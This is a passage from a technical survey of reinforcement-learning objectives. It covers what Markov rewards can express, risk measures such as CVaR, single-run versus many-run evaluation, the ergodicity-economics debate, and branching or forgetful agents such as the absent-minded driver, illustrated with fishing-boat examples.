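Whether a reward can express a preference can also depend on whether the acceptable policies must be equally good. If the owner objects only to using lines on both grounds, a reward of 1 for nets and 0 for lines ranks the other three policies above that one. But no reward can make those three equally good without making the fourth equally good too.

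Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to test whether any reward expresses a given task. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the agent receives each one. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none. In tests on small random environments, nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express, and there were more of these when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. A task can also be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, which is a problem for designers who don't know the environment.

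### Adding memory to the state

The owner's task becomes expressible if the state includes the gear that the boat used in the north. This splits the southern state into "south after nets" and "south after lines". The reward is 1 for using lines in "south after nets" or nets in "south after lines", and 0 for everything else. Each acceptable policy then has a return of γ over two weeks, and the others have a return of 0.

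The number of extra states needed depends on what the task requires the agent to remember. One is enough here, but rewarding a boat for its first visit to each of 20 fishing grounds requires a record of which grounds it has visited, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible records. If the state is the whole history, the number of states grows exponentially with time. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a state containing everything relevant to an agent's preferences may have infinitely many values, even if the environment has finitely many states.

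The agent needs access to this memory too. If the owner keeps track of the gear but the agent's state doesn't include it, using lines in the south will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason the agent can observe. The agent then faces a POMDP, and methods that assume an MDP may fail.

Using several rewards can avoid the need for memory. Suppose one reward gives 1 for nets and another gives 1 for lines. Over two weeks, every acceptable policy has a return of at least γ on both rewards, while every unacceptable policy has a return of 0 on one of them, so requiring a return of at least γ on both separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one or more rewards to single out a set of acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues note that gaining this extra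 expressive power means violating at least one of their axioms.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares discounted Markov rewards with sixteen alternatives. One method counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. The paper considers whole rankings because training may never find the best policy, in which case it matters how the remaining policies are ranked.

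They prove that each of the five methods below can express a task that the other four cannot. For each method, the last column gives a simple example of something that it can express and a discounted Markov reward cannot.

| Method | How it scores a policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected return, with rewards that depend on a small memory | Use different gear on the two grounds |
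| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical statement about the trajectory is true | Reach port eventually, however late |
| Limit average reward | Reward per step in the long run | Move to the better ground eventually, however late |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected return minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | Prefer an even mixture of two actions to either alone |
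| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function of the expected return | Keep the expected catch as close as possible to a quota |

Discounted rewards can fail to express a task that must be completed "eventually", because such a task allows any delay. Suppose a boat's task is to reach port eventually, and each day it heads for port with probability p and otherwise stays at sea. It eventually reaches port for every p above 0, but never does if p = 0. All positive values of p are therefore equally good, and better than p = 0. But discounted value changes continuously with p, so if it is the same for all positive p, it must also be the same at p = 0.

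Some methods, such as listing the desired ranking of policies directly, can express far more than a Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general. Abel and Ho point out that Markov rewards remain popular largely for computational reasons, since they let the agent use the Bellman equation. Many methods that learn a reward from human feedback assign a number to each transition, so they assume that a Markov reward can express the task.

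### Risks that no reward can offset

Continuity fails if an outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies any additional chance of it. Suppose a boat owner feels this way about the boat sinking, and prefers a good season to a poor one. Continuity requires some lottery between a good season and a sinking to be exactly as good as a poor season. But the lottery is worse than a poor season if it carries any chance of sinking, and better if it carries none, so no such lottery exists.

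In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, the agent still maximises expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the next ones only if the first are equal. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend this result to MDPs with rewards that are also lists of this kind, which they call lexicographic MDPs. If temporal γ-indifference holds with a constant γ, the equation u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h) still applies, with u and r now lists.

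A large penalty for sinking can only approximate such preferences. Suppose one plan has a 0.10% chance of sinking and earns 100, while another has a 0.09% chance and earns 1. The owner prefers the second plan, but a single reward produces this preference only if the penalty is above 99/0.0001 = 990,000. For any fixed penalty, a small enough difference in risk leads to the wrong choice. If the owner has finitely many plans, some penalty is large enough, but finding it requires knowing how small the differences in risk can be.

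Lexicographic preferences can make an agent extremely cautious. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, the agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, and pursues reward only when two routes are equally safe. Such exact ties are rare outside small examples. A boat owner with these preferences will never let the boat leave port if staying there is even slightly safer.

### Tastes that depend on the past

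Temporal γ-indifference also fails when past experience changes what the agent wants. Suppose a skipper's satisfaction each week is the catch c minus a habit level x, which starts at 0 and becomes (x + c)/2 after each catch. At first, a single week with a catch of 1 gives a satisfaction of 1, which is better than retiring at 0. But a catch of 4 raises the habit level to 2, so a catch of 1 the next week would give a satisfaction of −1, and the preference between the two futures reverses.

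*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) allows preferences to depend on the history in problems with a finite horizon. It replaces the discounted sum with two more general rules. The first combines the utilities of the possible next situations into a single number, and the second combines that number with what the agent consumes now. In the standard model, the first rule takes an average, and the second multiplies that average by γ and adds the current reward. In Haskell's model, both rules can take other forms and can depend on the history. The agent must still be consistent over time, so if it will prefer a plan whatever happens next, it must prefer that plan now.

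Haskell then looks for the smallest state that makes a Bellman equation possible again. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same physical situation, the agent is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any further step they share. For the skipper, catches of 4 and then 2 leave the same habit level, 2, as catches of 0 and then 4. The state can therefore include the habit level instead of the list of catches, and c − x is then an ordinary Markov reward. If preferences depend on every detail of the past, no two histories can share a state, so the state is no smaller than the full history.

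### Discounts that vary from place to place

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows a different discount for each transition, whereas the standard MDP has a single γ. Pitis shows how much this restriction matters with an agent that walks along a cliff for ever. There are three paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The designer values the possible plans as follows:

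| Starting path | Go down as soon as possible | Take one more step, then go down | Stay for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Middle | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Low | – | – | 100 |

With a fixed γ, the first two columns determine the rewards. A step along the high path must earn 60 − 70γ, and a step along the middle path must earn 70 − 80γ. The middle path earns 10(1 − γ) more per step, so staying on it for ever is worth 10 more than staying on the high path, whatever γ is. But the designer values the high path 50 more than the middle path.

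Varying the discount solves the problem. A step along the high path can earn 25 with a discount of 0.5, and a step along the middle path can earn 0 with a discount of 0.875. These numbers reproduce all the values for the two paths. Pitis derives such discounts from a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and three more about planning over time.

Under these axioms, a discount can exceed 1 as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. In one variant, a step along the high path has a discount of 1.2, but half the time the agent trips, slides down to the middle path and continues down from there. The value U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5. The sum stays finite because the agent cannot stay on the high path forever.

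A single γ is still enough to identify the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives every action its correct value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. On the cliff, an agent with these rewards will go down as soon as possible, as the designer wants. But with γ = 0.9, staying on the high path for ever is worth −30 to the agent, while jumping to the middle path and staying there is worth −20. If it never discovers the low path, it will leave the high path, which the designer values at 50, for the middle path, which the designer values at 0.

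## Judging a policy by one run or by many

Even once the rewards are fixed, the number of runs used to judge a policy may matter. For example, the owner of a hundred fishing boats cares about the fleet's average catch, while a skipper with one boat cares about that boat's catch in a single season. If the score is a sum of rewards, the owner and the skipper should still rank policies in the same order. For many other objectives, the best policy for the fleet can be a poor one for the single boat.

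### Why a sum of rewards gives the same answer for any number of runs

Suppose an agent follows the same policy in K independent runs, with returns G₁ to G_K. The expected average is

E[(G₁ + … + G_K)/K] = (E[G₁] + … + E[G_K])/K = E[G₁],

because expectation is linear. The skipper's weather plan has an expected score of 8 whether the owner watches one day or a thousand. Extra days make the average less variable, but they don't move its expectation.

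The same fact holds for the time an agent spends in each situation. The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The value of the policy is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)/(1 − γ), which is linear in d. A single run also has an occupancy, d̂, which counts the states and actions that actually occurred. It varies from run to run, and its average is d. Because value is linear, averaging the scores of many runs gives the same result as scoring their average occupancy.

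A general-utility MDP replaces the sum of rewards with any function f of the occupancy d, usually to be minimised. If f is convex, meaning that its value at a mixture of two occupancies is never higher than the same mixture of its values at each, the model is a convex MDP. For exploration, f can be Σ d log d, which is lowest when the agent divides its time evenly. For imitation, f can be the sum of squared differences between the agent's occupancy and a demonstrator's. A fixed reward per visit cannot replace either function, because the benefit of another visit to a state depends on how much time the agent already spends there.

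### The same coin over one run, two runs and infinitely many

When f is nonlinear, applying f to the average of the runs can give a different result from applying f to each run and then averaging. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives an example in which the agent makes one choice, moving from the start state to state 1 or state 2 and staying there for ever. The cost is the sum of the squared occupancies of the three states, so it is low when the agent spreads its time across them.

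With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1 and the rest of the run has weight 0.9. The loss is the sum of the squared occupancies. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two final states has an average occupancy of 0.1 in the first state and 0.45 in each final state, giving a loss of 0.01 + 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.415. But every individual run spends 0.9 of its weight in one final state, so its loss is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. If occupancy is averaged over two runs, the loss is 0.82 when the coin lands the same way twice and 0.415 when it doesn't. These cases are equally likely, so the expected loss is about 0.618.

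| Number of runs | Toss a fair coin | Always choose state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.456 | 0.82 |
| Infinitely many | 0.415 | 0.82 |

Over infinitely many runs the coin is the best policy, and over one run it is no better than anything else.

The gap is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a convex f and a random quantity X, f(E[X]) ≤ E[f(X)]. Averaging first lets opposite runs cancel out, so the infinite-run cost is never higher than the cost over K runs. Santos and colleagues also give a lower bound on the difference:

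cost over K runs − cost over infinitely many ≥ (c/2K) Σ Var[d̂(s, a)],

where c measures how strongly f curves and the variances are those of a single run. For the sum of squares, c = 2. The occupancy of each final state has a variance of 0.2025, so the bound is 0.405/K, which is exactly the gap in the table.

The two versions of the objective also express different preferences. Over one run, each trajectory has its own cost and the agent minimises the average cost, so its preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Over infinitely many runs, the agent is indifferent between state 1 and state 2 but prefers a coin toss between them to either one, which violates the independence axiom.

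### When one long run is enough

Without discounting, judging a policy by one endless run can give the same result as judging it by many. Suppose that under every deterministic stationary policy the agent ends up in the same group of states, however the run starts, and keeps revisiting all of them. Almost every run then spends the same long-run share of time in each state, and Santos and colleagues prove that, for a continuous and bounded f, the number of runs doesn't affect a stationary policy's cost. The coin-toss example doesn't meet this condition, because each run gets stuck in the one state the toss selects. The cost is 1 when computed from any single run's shares of time, but ½ when computed from the shares averaged over all runs.

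Adding a small chance of moving from any state to any other removed the gap in long-run cost. The gap remained under discounting, because early steps keep their weight however long the run lasts. At γ = 0.9, the first seven steps carry more than half of the total weight. An infinite horizon therefore doesn't close the gap by itself, contrary to a suggestion in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022).

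### Remembering where one has been

An agent judged on one run may need to remember its past, even if it can see the current state. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to visit every part of both. If it chooses by its current position alone, it should toss a coin to pick a room each time it stands between them. It then explores the same room twice in half of all runs, whereas an agent with memory visits one room and then the other.

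A clock would solve this problem, since the agent knows at which step it will be back between the rooms. But if it enters a random room first, the agent has to remember which one, because it can't work out where to go next from the time alone.

Over infinitely many runs, memory gives no advantage. For any policy with memory, there is a memoryless policy that takes each action, in each state and at each step, as often on average as the original. In the example, the original turns left on its second visit to the middle in half of all runs, so the memoryless policy tosses a coin there. Both policies have the same occupancy, although their individual trajectories differ. Mutti and colleagues prove that if every optimal memoryless policy must randomise after some history, memory would let the agent do better from there.

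Whether the agent needs to randomise also depends on the number of runs. With infinitely many runs, it may need to, as in the coin-toss example. With one run and full memory, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because treating the whole history as the state turns the task into an ordinary MDP whose only reward comes at the end.

In one experiment, Mutti and colleagues asked an agent to imitate an expert that spends a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. Over 12 steps, the best policy with memory matched these shares exactly in every run. The policy designed for infinitely many runs often missed them, because it only had to match them on average. An agent that picked its state independently at each step, with probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔, would also have the right shares on average, but it would split the 12 steps into exactly four and eight in only about 24% of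 runs.

### Planning for a single run

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Mutti and colleagues could solve only very small problems this way. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) replace the history with a running occupancy, a table with an entry for each pair of state and action. At step t, the agent adds γᵗ to the entry for the state it was in and the action it took. The current state and this table contain everything the final cost depends on, so together they form the state of an ordinary MDP.

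The table is easier to update than a list of past events, but there are still as many possible tables as histories. Santos and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for smooth convex costs. In their proof, the agent decides in turn whether to include each number in a series, and the cost is the squared difference between the sum of the included numbers and a target. A policy with zero cost exists only if some of the numbers add up to the target, and deciding whether any do is a standard NP-hard problem.

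Santos and colleagues' method chooses one action at a time instead of working out a complete policy. At each step it uses Monte Carlo tree search to run 4,000 simulations of possible continuations from the current situation, concentrating on the promising ones. The agent then takes one action, observes the result and searches again. They compared this method with random actions and with the optimal policy for infinitely many runs, using ten runs per setting and γ = 0.9. The table gives the average cost of a run in three standard test environments.

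| Task and environment | Random actions | Best policy for infinitely many runs | Planning for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, Frozen Lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, Mountain Car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, Frozen Lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, Mountain Car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

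In a single run, the policy planned for infinitely many runs explores hardly better than random actions. Planning for one run did better in every test except the Taxi imitation task, where the two performed about equally. This method needs a simulator of the environment, and its table of running occupancies becomes unwieldy when there are many states and actions.

### A bet that grows on average and shrinks for almost everyone

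The criteria so far average over possible futures, even when the agent will live through only one. Some researchers object to this averaging. Their standard example is a bet on a fair coin that multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler with equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round.

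After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, while median wealth is about half a percent of it. A gambler needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, only about one gambler in 7,000 is ahead. The mean keeps rising because these few have enormous fortunes.

Here, a process is called ergodic if the average over time in one run equals the average over many possible runs. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) therefore argues that a lone gambler should ignore the mean, because it averages over parallel gamblers whose winnings the individual can't share. It proposes maximising the long-run growth rate of a single gambler's wealth instead. Of two options, the one with the higher growth rate leads to more wealth with a probability that approaches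 1 over time.

When each round multiplies wealth by a random factor, this means maximising the expected logarithm of that factor, because the logarithm turns products into sums and the average of many independent terms converges to their expected value. For the coin bet, the expected logarithm is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053, so the gambler should not stake everything. When each round instead adds a random amount to wealth, the gambler should, by the same argument, maximise expected wealth. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), by Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, points out that fluctuations that leave the mean unchanged reduce long-run growth in the multiplicative case but not in the additive one.

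### The reply from expected-utility theory

Expected-utility theorists agree about the arithmetic. They would also advise most people against staking everything, because for most people a second million is worth less than the first. Suppose the gambler may stake any fixed fraction of current wealth in each round. The best fraction depends on the utility of wealth x:

| Utility of wealth | Best fraction to stake | Mean wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
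|---|---|---|---|
| x | All | 131 | 0.005 |
| √x | Half | 11.8 | 1 |
| ln x | A quarter | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The last row shows the gambler who maximises long-run growth. After 100 rounds, this gambler has about a 96% chance of being ahead of one who stakes everything. Someone whose preferences fit the middle row accepts a typical result of no growth in exchange for a better chance of a large gain, and this is not a mistake about probabilities.

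*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) finds the same pattern for investors who divide their money between stocks and a safe asset. Under the growth rule, the share in stocks is their expected extra return divided by the variance of their returns. Expected-utility theory divides this share by the investor's risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If stocks return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, the growth rule puts all the money in stocks, while an investor with a risk aversion of 2 puts in half. Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson had objected in 1974 that the law of large numbers does not justify replacing every utility function with the logarithm.

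Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, reject the criticism that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those of one-off choices. Its usual justification rests on axioms about preferences rather than on averages over time or parallel worlds, so expected utility can be a sensible guide even if nobody receives exactly that utility.

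They also give a counterexample to the growth rule. Someone with $10,000 must choose between three rounds of process A and three rounds of process B. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10 to the power −200,000. In powers of ten, the average growth per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so A is better under the growth rule. But B leads to $10 million with a probability above 99.9%.

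The example shows that Peters and Adamou's claim about long runs gives little guidance when the run is short, and Doctor and colleagues can adjust the numbers to suit any fixed number of rounds. The example doesn't refute the claim, since anyone who stays in process B for tens of thousands of rounds will almost certainly be ruined. A different difficulty arises when the date of a payment is uncertain but its amount is not. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) finds that no utility function of wealth reproduces the growth rule for such bets.

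Peters and Adamou reply that their theory is testable because it predicts that people's apparent utility functions should change when their wealth starts growing by multiplication instead of addition. They cite experiments that found such changes. Doctor and colleagues object that in an early version of one experiment, the participants' choices affected a single payment at the end, so it was wrong to analyse each round as a separate choice.

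For a reward-maximising agent, the dispute comes down to the choice of reward. An agent that maximises the ordinary expected return will also maximise long-run growth if its reward for each round is the change in the logarithm of wealth. If the reward is instead the change in wealth itself, it will stake everything in every round and almost certainly end up with nearly nothing.

### Scoring the worst runs

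A designer can also keep the original reward and replace the expectation with a risk measure, which is another way to reduce the distribution of returns to one number. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst share α of runs. CVaR equals the ordinary expectation at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α approaches 0 (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025).

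The skipper's weather plan returns 12 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. For α above 0.4, its CVaR is 12 − 4/α. Staying inshore returns 6 for certain, so the skipper should stay inshore if α is below ⅔ and follow the weather plan if α is above ⅔.

CVaR can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a morning's fishing brings the agent either 10 or 0, with equal probability. In the afternoon, the agent can take a safe 3 or a gamble that brings 8 or 0, again with equal probability. Let α = ½ and γ = 1.

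The worst half of days, as judged at dawn, are those with a bad morning, because a day returns at least 10 after a good morning and at most 8 after a bad one. The score is therefore the average return after a bad morning, which is 4 with the gamble and 3 without it, so the best plan is to gamble after a bad morning. But if the skipper applies the same measure at noon on such a day to the afternoon alone, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes bring 0, and the skipper takes the safe 3. A skipper who reasons this way every day has a score of 3 instead of 4.

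The reversal happens because the worst half of afternoons differs from the afternoons of the worst half of days. After a bad morning, every possible afternoon falls in the worst half of days, so a skipper judging at dawn should plan to maximise the average over all of them.

### Keeping to the plan by remembering the return so far

The remedy uses a second formula for CVaR:

CVaR(G) = max over b of [ b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] ].

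For a fixed threshold b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall, the average amount by which the return falls below b. This is an ordinary expectation, so the Bellman equation applies again if the state includes how much of the threshold remains. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the agent subtracts each reward from the threshold on receiving it.

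In the example, b = 8 is one of the best thresholds. After a bad morning, the remaining threshold is still 8. The safe choice falls short of it by 5, and the gamble falls short by an average of 4 (8 half the time), so the skipper gambles as planned. After a good morning, the remaining threshold is −2, and neither choice can fall short. The right action in the afternoon depends on the morning's catch, even though that catch doesn't affect what can be caught in the afternoon.

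*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott with introducing this method in 2011. Like the running occupancy, the remaining threshold stores only the information about the past needed to compute the final score. The agent still has to find the best initial threshold, for example by trying many values. If rewards are discounted, it also needs to know the discount weight on the next reward. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) reports that the past return and this weight are enough for a broader family of risk measures.

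Another way to avoid the reversal is to use a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR at every step, working backwards from the last. Plans are then consistent, but the score can be much more pessimistic. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) compares this measure with CVaR of the total cost in an example where the worst half of runs have total costs of 4 and 2, for an average of 3. The nested score is 4 because it counts the bad outcome at both steps. If ten steps each cost 2 or 0 with equal probability, the worst half of runs cost about 12.5 on average, while the nested score is 20, a total that occurs once in 1,024 runs.

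The nested score can also change with the timing of events. In the two-step example, if one draw at the start settled the total cost, with the same probabilities, the nested score would be 3 instead of 4. Grand-Clément explains that, under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic risk measure is both consistent over time and independent of this timing. This measure is the formula (1/λ) ln E[exp(λG)] from the section on fully observed environments, including its limits, which are the plain expectation and the extreme cases.

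An agent using the entropic measure can still need memory when its objective is not a sum of rewards. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) apply the measure to a robot that should divide its time evenly among three rooms but may suffer permanent damage on the way to the third. If the robot is nearly neutral towards risk, it tries to reach the third room. If it is more cautious, it keeps alternating between the first two. The robot generally has to remember where it has been, whereas an agent using the same measure with a sum of rewards can choose its actions from the current state and time step alone.

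## Agents that are copied or that forget

In every model so far, a run is a single sequence in which the agent takes one action, gets one observation and acts again. When a program splits a job among several servers, its run forms a tree, because each part of the job may split again. An agent that forgets where it is must follow the same rule at points it can't tell apart. In both cases one policy acts at several places in the same run, which can make it unclear which action is best, and even what the agent should maximise.

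### Runs that branch

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) studies a model in which each entity has a type, such as "main job" or "subtask". Each action the controller applies to an entity replaces it with a random, possibly empty, list of new entities. The probability of each list depends only on the entity's type and the action. In an ordinary MDP, the list always contains exactly one entity.

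In their example, a job takes 8 hours on the main server. The controller can instead spend 1 hour splitting it into three tasks and merging the results. A reliable server finishes a task in 1.6 hours. An unreliable one takes 1 hour but fails with probability 0.4 and must start again, so it needs 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 hours on average. The aim is to minimise the sum of all running times, so the best plan is to split the job and use the reliable server, for a total of 1 + 3 × 1.6 = 5.8 hours.

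The model assumes that entities don't affect one another, so the value of a list is the sum of the values of its members. In terms of rewards, the Bellman equation becomes

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E( V*(s₁) + … + V*(s_N) ) ],

where s₁ to s_N are the entities that replace s. Hahn and colleagues minimise undiscounted costs, and prove that some optimal policy chooses each action from the entity's type alone.

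The sum can be infinite if entities multiply too fast. In a second version of the example, an urgent job interrupts the reliable server with probability 0.3. Each urgent job takes 0.1 hours and leads to two more with probability 0.3, so its expected total time x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.3 × 2x, which gives x = 0.25. Interruptions therefore add an expected 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 hours to each task on the reliable server, just enough to make the unreliable one better. If an urgent job led to two more with probability 0.5 or higher, the expected time would be infinite. Discounting keeps the sum finite only if it outweighs the growth. If every entity leaves two successors, the contraction argument works only for γ below ½.

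Du and Chen (2022), in *Branching Reinforcement Learning*, study online shops that show a customer several categories at once, each of which may lead to a further list. The agent chooses a set A of m items, and the customer clicks on item a with probability q(s, a). With a finite number of steps, the Bellman equation is

V_h(s) = max over A of Σ q(s, a) [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) ],

where h is the current step, the first sum runs over the items in A and the second over next states. Du and Chen assume that q is at most 1/m, so that on average no more than one branch continues from each state. Without this limit, an early mistake can affect exponentially many later states, and they prove that every learning algorithm then has regret that grows exponentially with the number of steps in some environment.

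### When only one copy has to succeed

The value of several copies is not always the sum of their individual values. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) considers data packets sent across an unreliable wireless network. Each copy of a packet reduces the total reward, but only one has to arrive. Suppose each copy arrives with probability ½, independently of the others, delivering the packet is worth 10, and each copy sent subtracts 1. Then the expected value of sending k copies is 10(1 − 0.5ᵏ) − k, which is 4 for one copy, 5.5 for two, 5.75 for three and 5.38 for four, so three is best.

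Choosing the best action for each copy separately can fail in this setting. Wolfe and colleagues simulated a choice between a steady arm, which averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy arm, which averages 5 with a standard deviation of 30. A single agent should choose the steady arm. With two copies, the better result averages 11 if both choose the steady arm, 20 if they choose different arms, and 22 if both choose the noisy arm. Their learning method therefore adds up costs copy by copy but estimates the benefit of success for each combination of actions.

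### Total reward and reward per copy

Suppose an agent can either copy itself, after which each copy earns a reward of 1, or stay single and earn 1.5. Copying gives a total reward of 2, which is more than 1.5, but a reward per copy of only 1. An instruction to maximise reward therefore doesn't determine what the agent should do until the designer specifies how to combine the copies' rewards.

Both rules can lead to strange choices. Suppose the number of copies doubles at every step and each copy earns 0.001 per step. With γ = 0.9, the total is infinite, so an agent that maximises total reward prefers this to remaining a single copy and earning 1,000 per step. An agent that maximises reward per copy can gain by removing unsuccessful copies. If one copy earns 1 and another earns 0, removing the second raises the average from ½ to 1, although neither copy earns more.

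If chance affects the number of copies, "reward per copy" is ambiguous. Suppose a fair coin toss leads either to three copies that earn 1 each or to a single agent that earns 0. Averaging within each outcome and then across the two outcomes gives ½. Averaging over all possible copies, each weighted by the probability of its outcome, gives 1.5/2 = ¾. If the agent could instead stay single and earn a certain 0.6, it should do so under the first method but toss the coin under the second.

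### What a randomly chosen copy has seen

Vanessa Kosoy's anthropic MDP is a branching model in which every copy is a learning agent that remembers its own history. The score is the expected return of a copy drawn at random from the population at a late step. Copying biases what a randomly drawn copy remembers. For example, if every copy that sees a red light splits into ten, a random copy will remember more red lights than one would expect from how often they occur.

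In one of Kosoy's examples, there are two states and three actions:

```
action A:   s0 → two copies in s0       s1 → one copy in s1
action B:   s0 → one copy in s0         s1 → two copies in s1
action C:   from either state → one copy, in s0 or s1 with probability 1/2 each
```

Suppose 100 copies in s0 take action C, and 50 end up in s0 and 50 in s1. If the whole population then takes A, there will be 100 copies in s0 and 50 in s1, so two thirds of the copies will remember that C led to s0. If the population takes B instead, only one third will. A population that keeps alternating between C and A will find that C leads to s0 with probability 2/3, and one that keeps alternating between C and B will find a probability of 1/3.

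No ordinary environment hypothesis fits both cases, because such a hypothesis predicts the next observation from the history and the latest action, and these are the same whether the population goes on to take A or B. An outside observer could still describe the whole population with an ordinary MDP, but that MDP wouldn't give an individual copy a single rule for predicting its own observations. The copy's apparent environment depends on its policy, as in Newcomb's problem.

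Even with only one action, the apparent probabilities can change over time. Suppose each copy in s0 moves to s1, and each copy in s1 becomes one copy in s0 and one in s1. If the population starts with one copy in s0, the share of copies whose history begins s0, s1, s1 is 1/2 after two steps, 2/3 after three, 3/5 after four and 5/8 after five, and it converges to about 0.618. Kosoy shows that when there is only one action and finitely many states, all reachable from one another, an ordinary Markov chain can describe these long-run frequencies. The chain weights each next state by how many descendants a copy in that state will have in the long run. With several actions, the number of descendants depends on the future policy, so these weights are no longer fixed.

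Kosoy's proposed solution uses infra-Bayesian evaluation, in which the agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis. In the hypothesis, an imaginary adversary picks a step n and guesses the agent's policy up to that step. The population develops under the guessed policy, and the agent then experiences the history of one copy chosen at random at step n. If the agent departs from the guessed policy, or reaches the end of that history, it receives the maximum reward from then on. The adversary minimises the agent's reward, so it has a reason to guess correctly.

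Kosoy argues that this hypothesis fits what a random copy sees at every step. If agents can learn it, the average copy at a late step should earn nearly the reward guaranteed by the best policy under the hypothesis. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that this guarantee equals the highest expected reward per copy that any policy can achieve. Kosoy also expects the argument to work for any fixed weighting of the copies, so the theory wouldn't need a single correct way to count them. Kosoy thinks that ordinary Bayesian agents most probably cannot learn such environments.

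### The absent-minded driver

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats copies of a program as a single agent with imperfect recall, meaning one that can forget information it once had. One copy may lack information that another has, just as a forgetful person may lack information they had yesterday. The paper's example is a recommendation system that runs on many phones, which cannot communicate during the day. If every phone follows the same deterministic rule, all users see the same content and the system learns little, so it should randomise.

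*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example of an agent that forgets. To get home, a driver must pass one motorway exit and leave at the next. The exits look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed an exit.

```
first exit ── continue ──> second exit ── continue ──> motel (1)
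    └── leave (0)               └── leave: home (4)
```

A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit has an expected payoff of

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver has to randomise separately at each exit, since a single coin toss before the journey only mixes the payoffs of 0 and 1. Randomising helps for the same reason it can help memoryless policies. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that an agent never needs to randomise if no single run can include two situations it cannot tell apart.

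### Why the driver wants to change the plan

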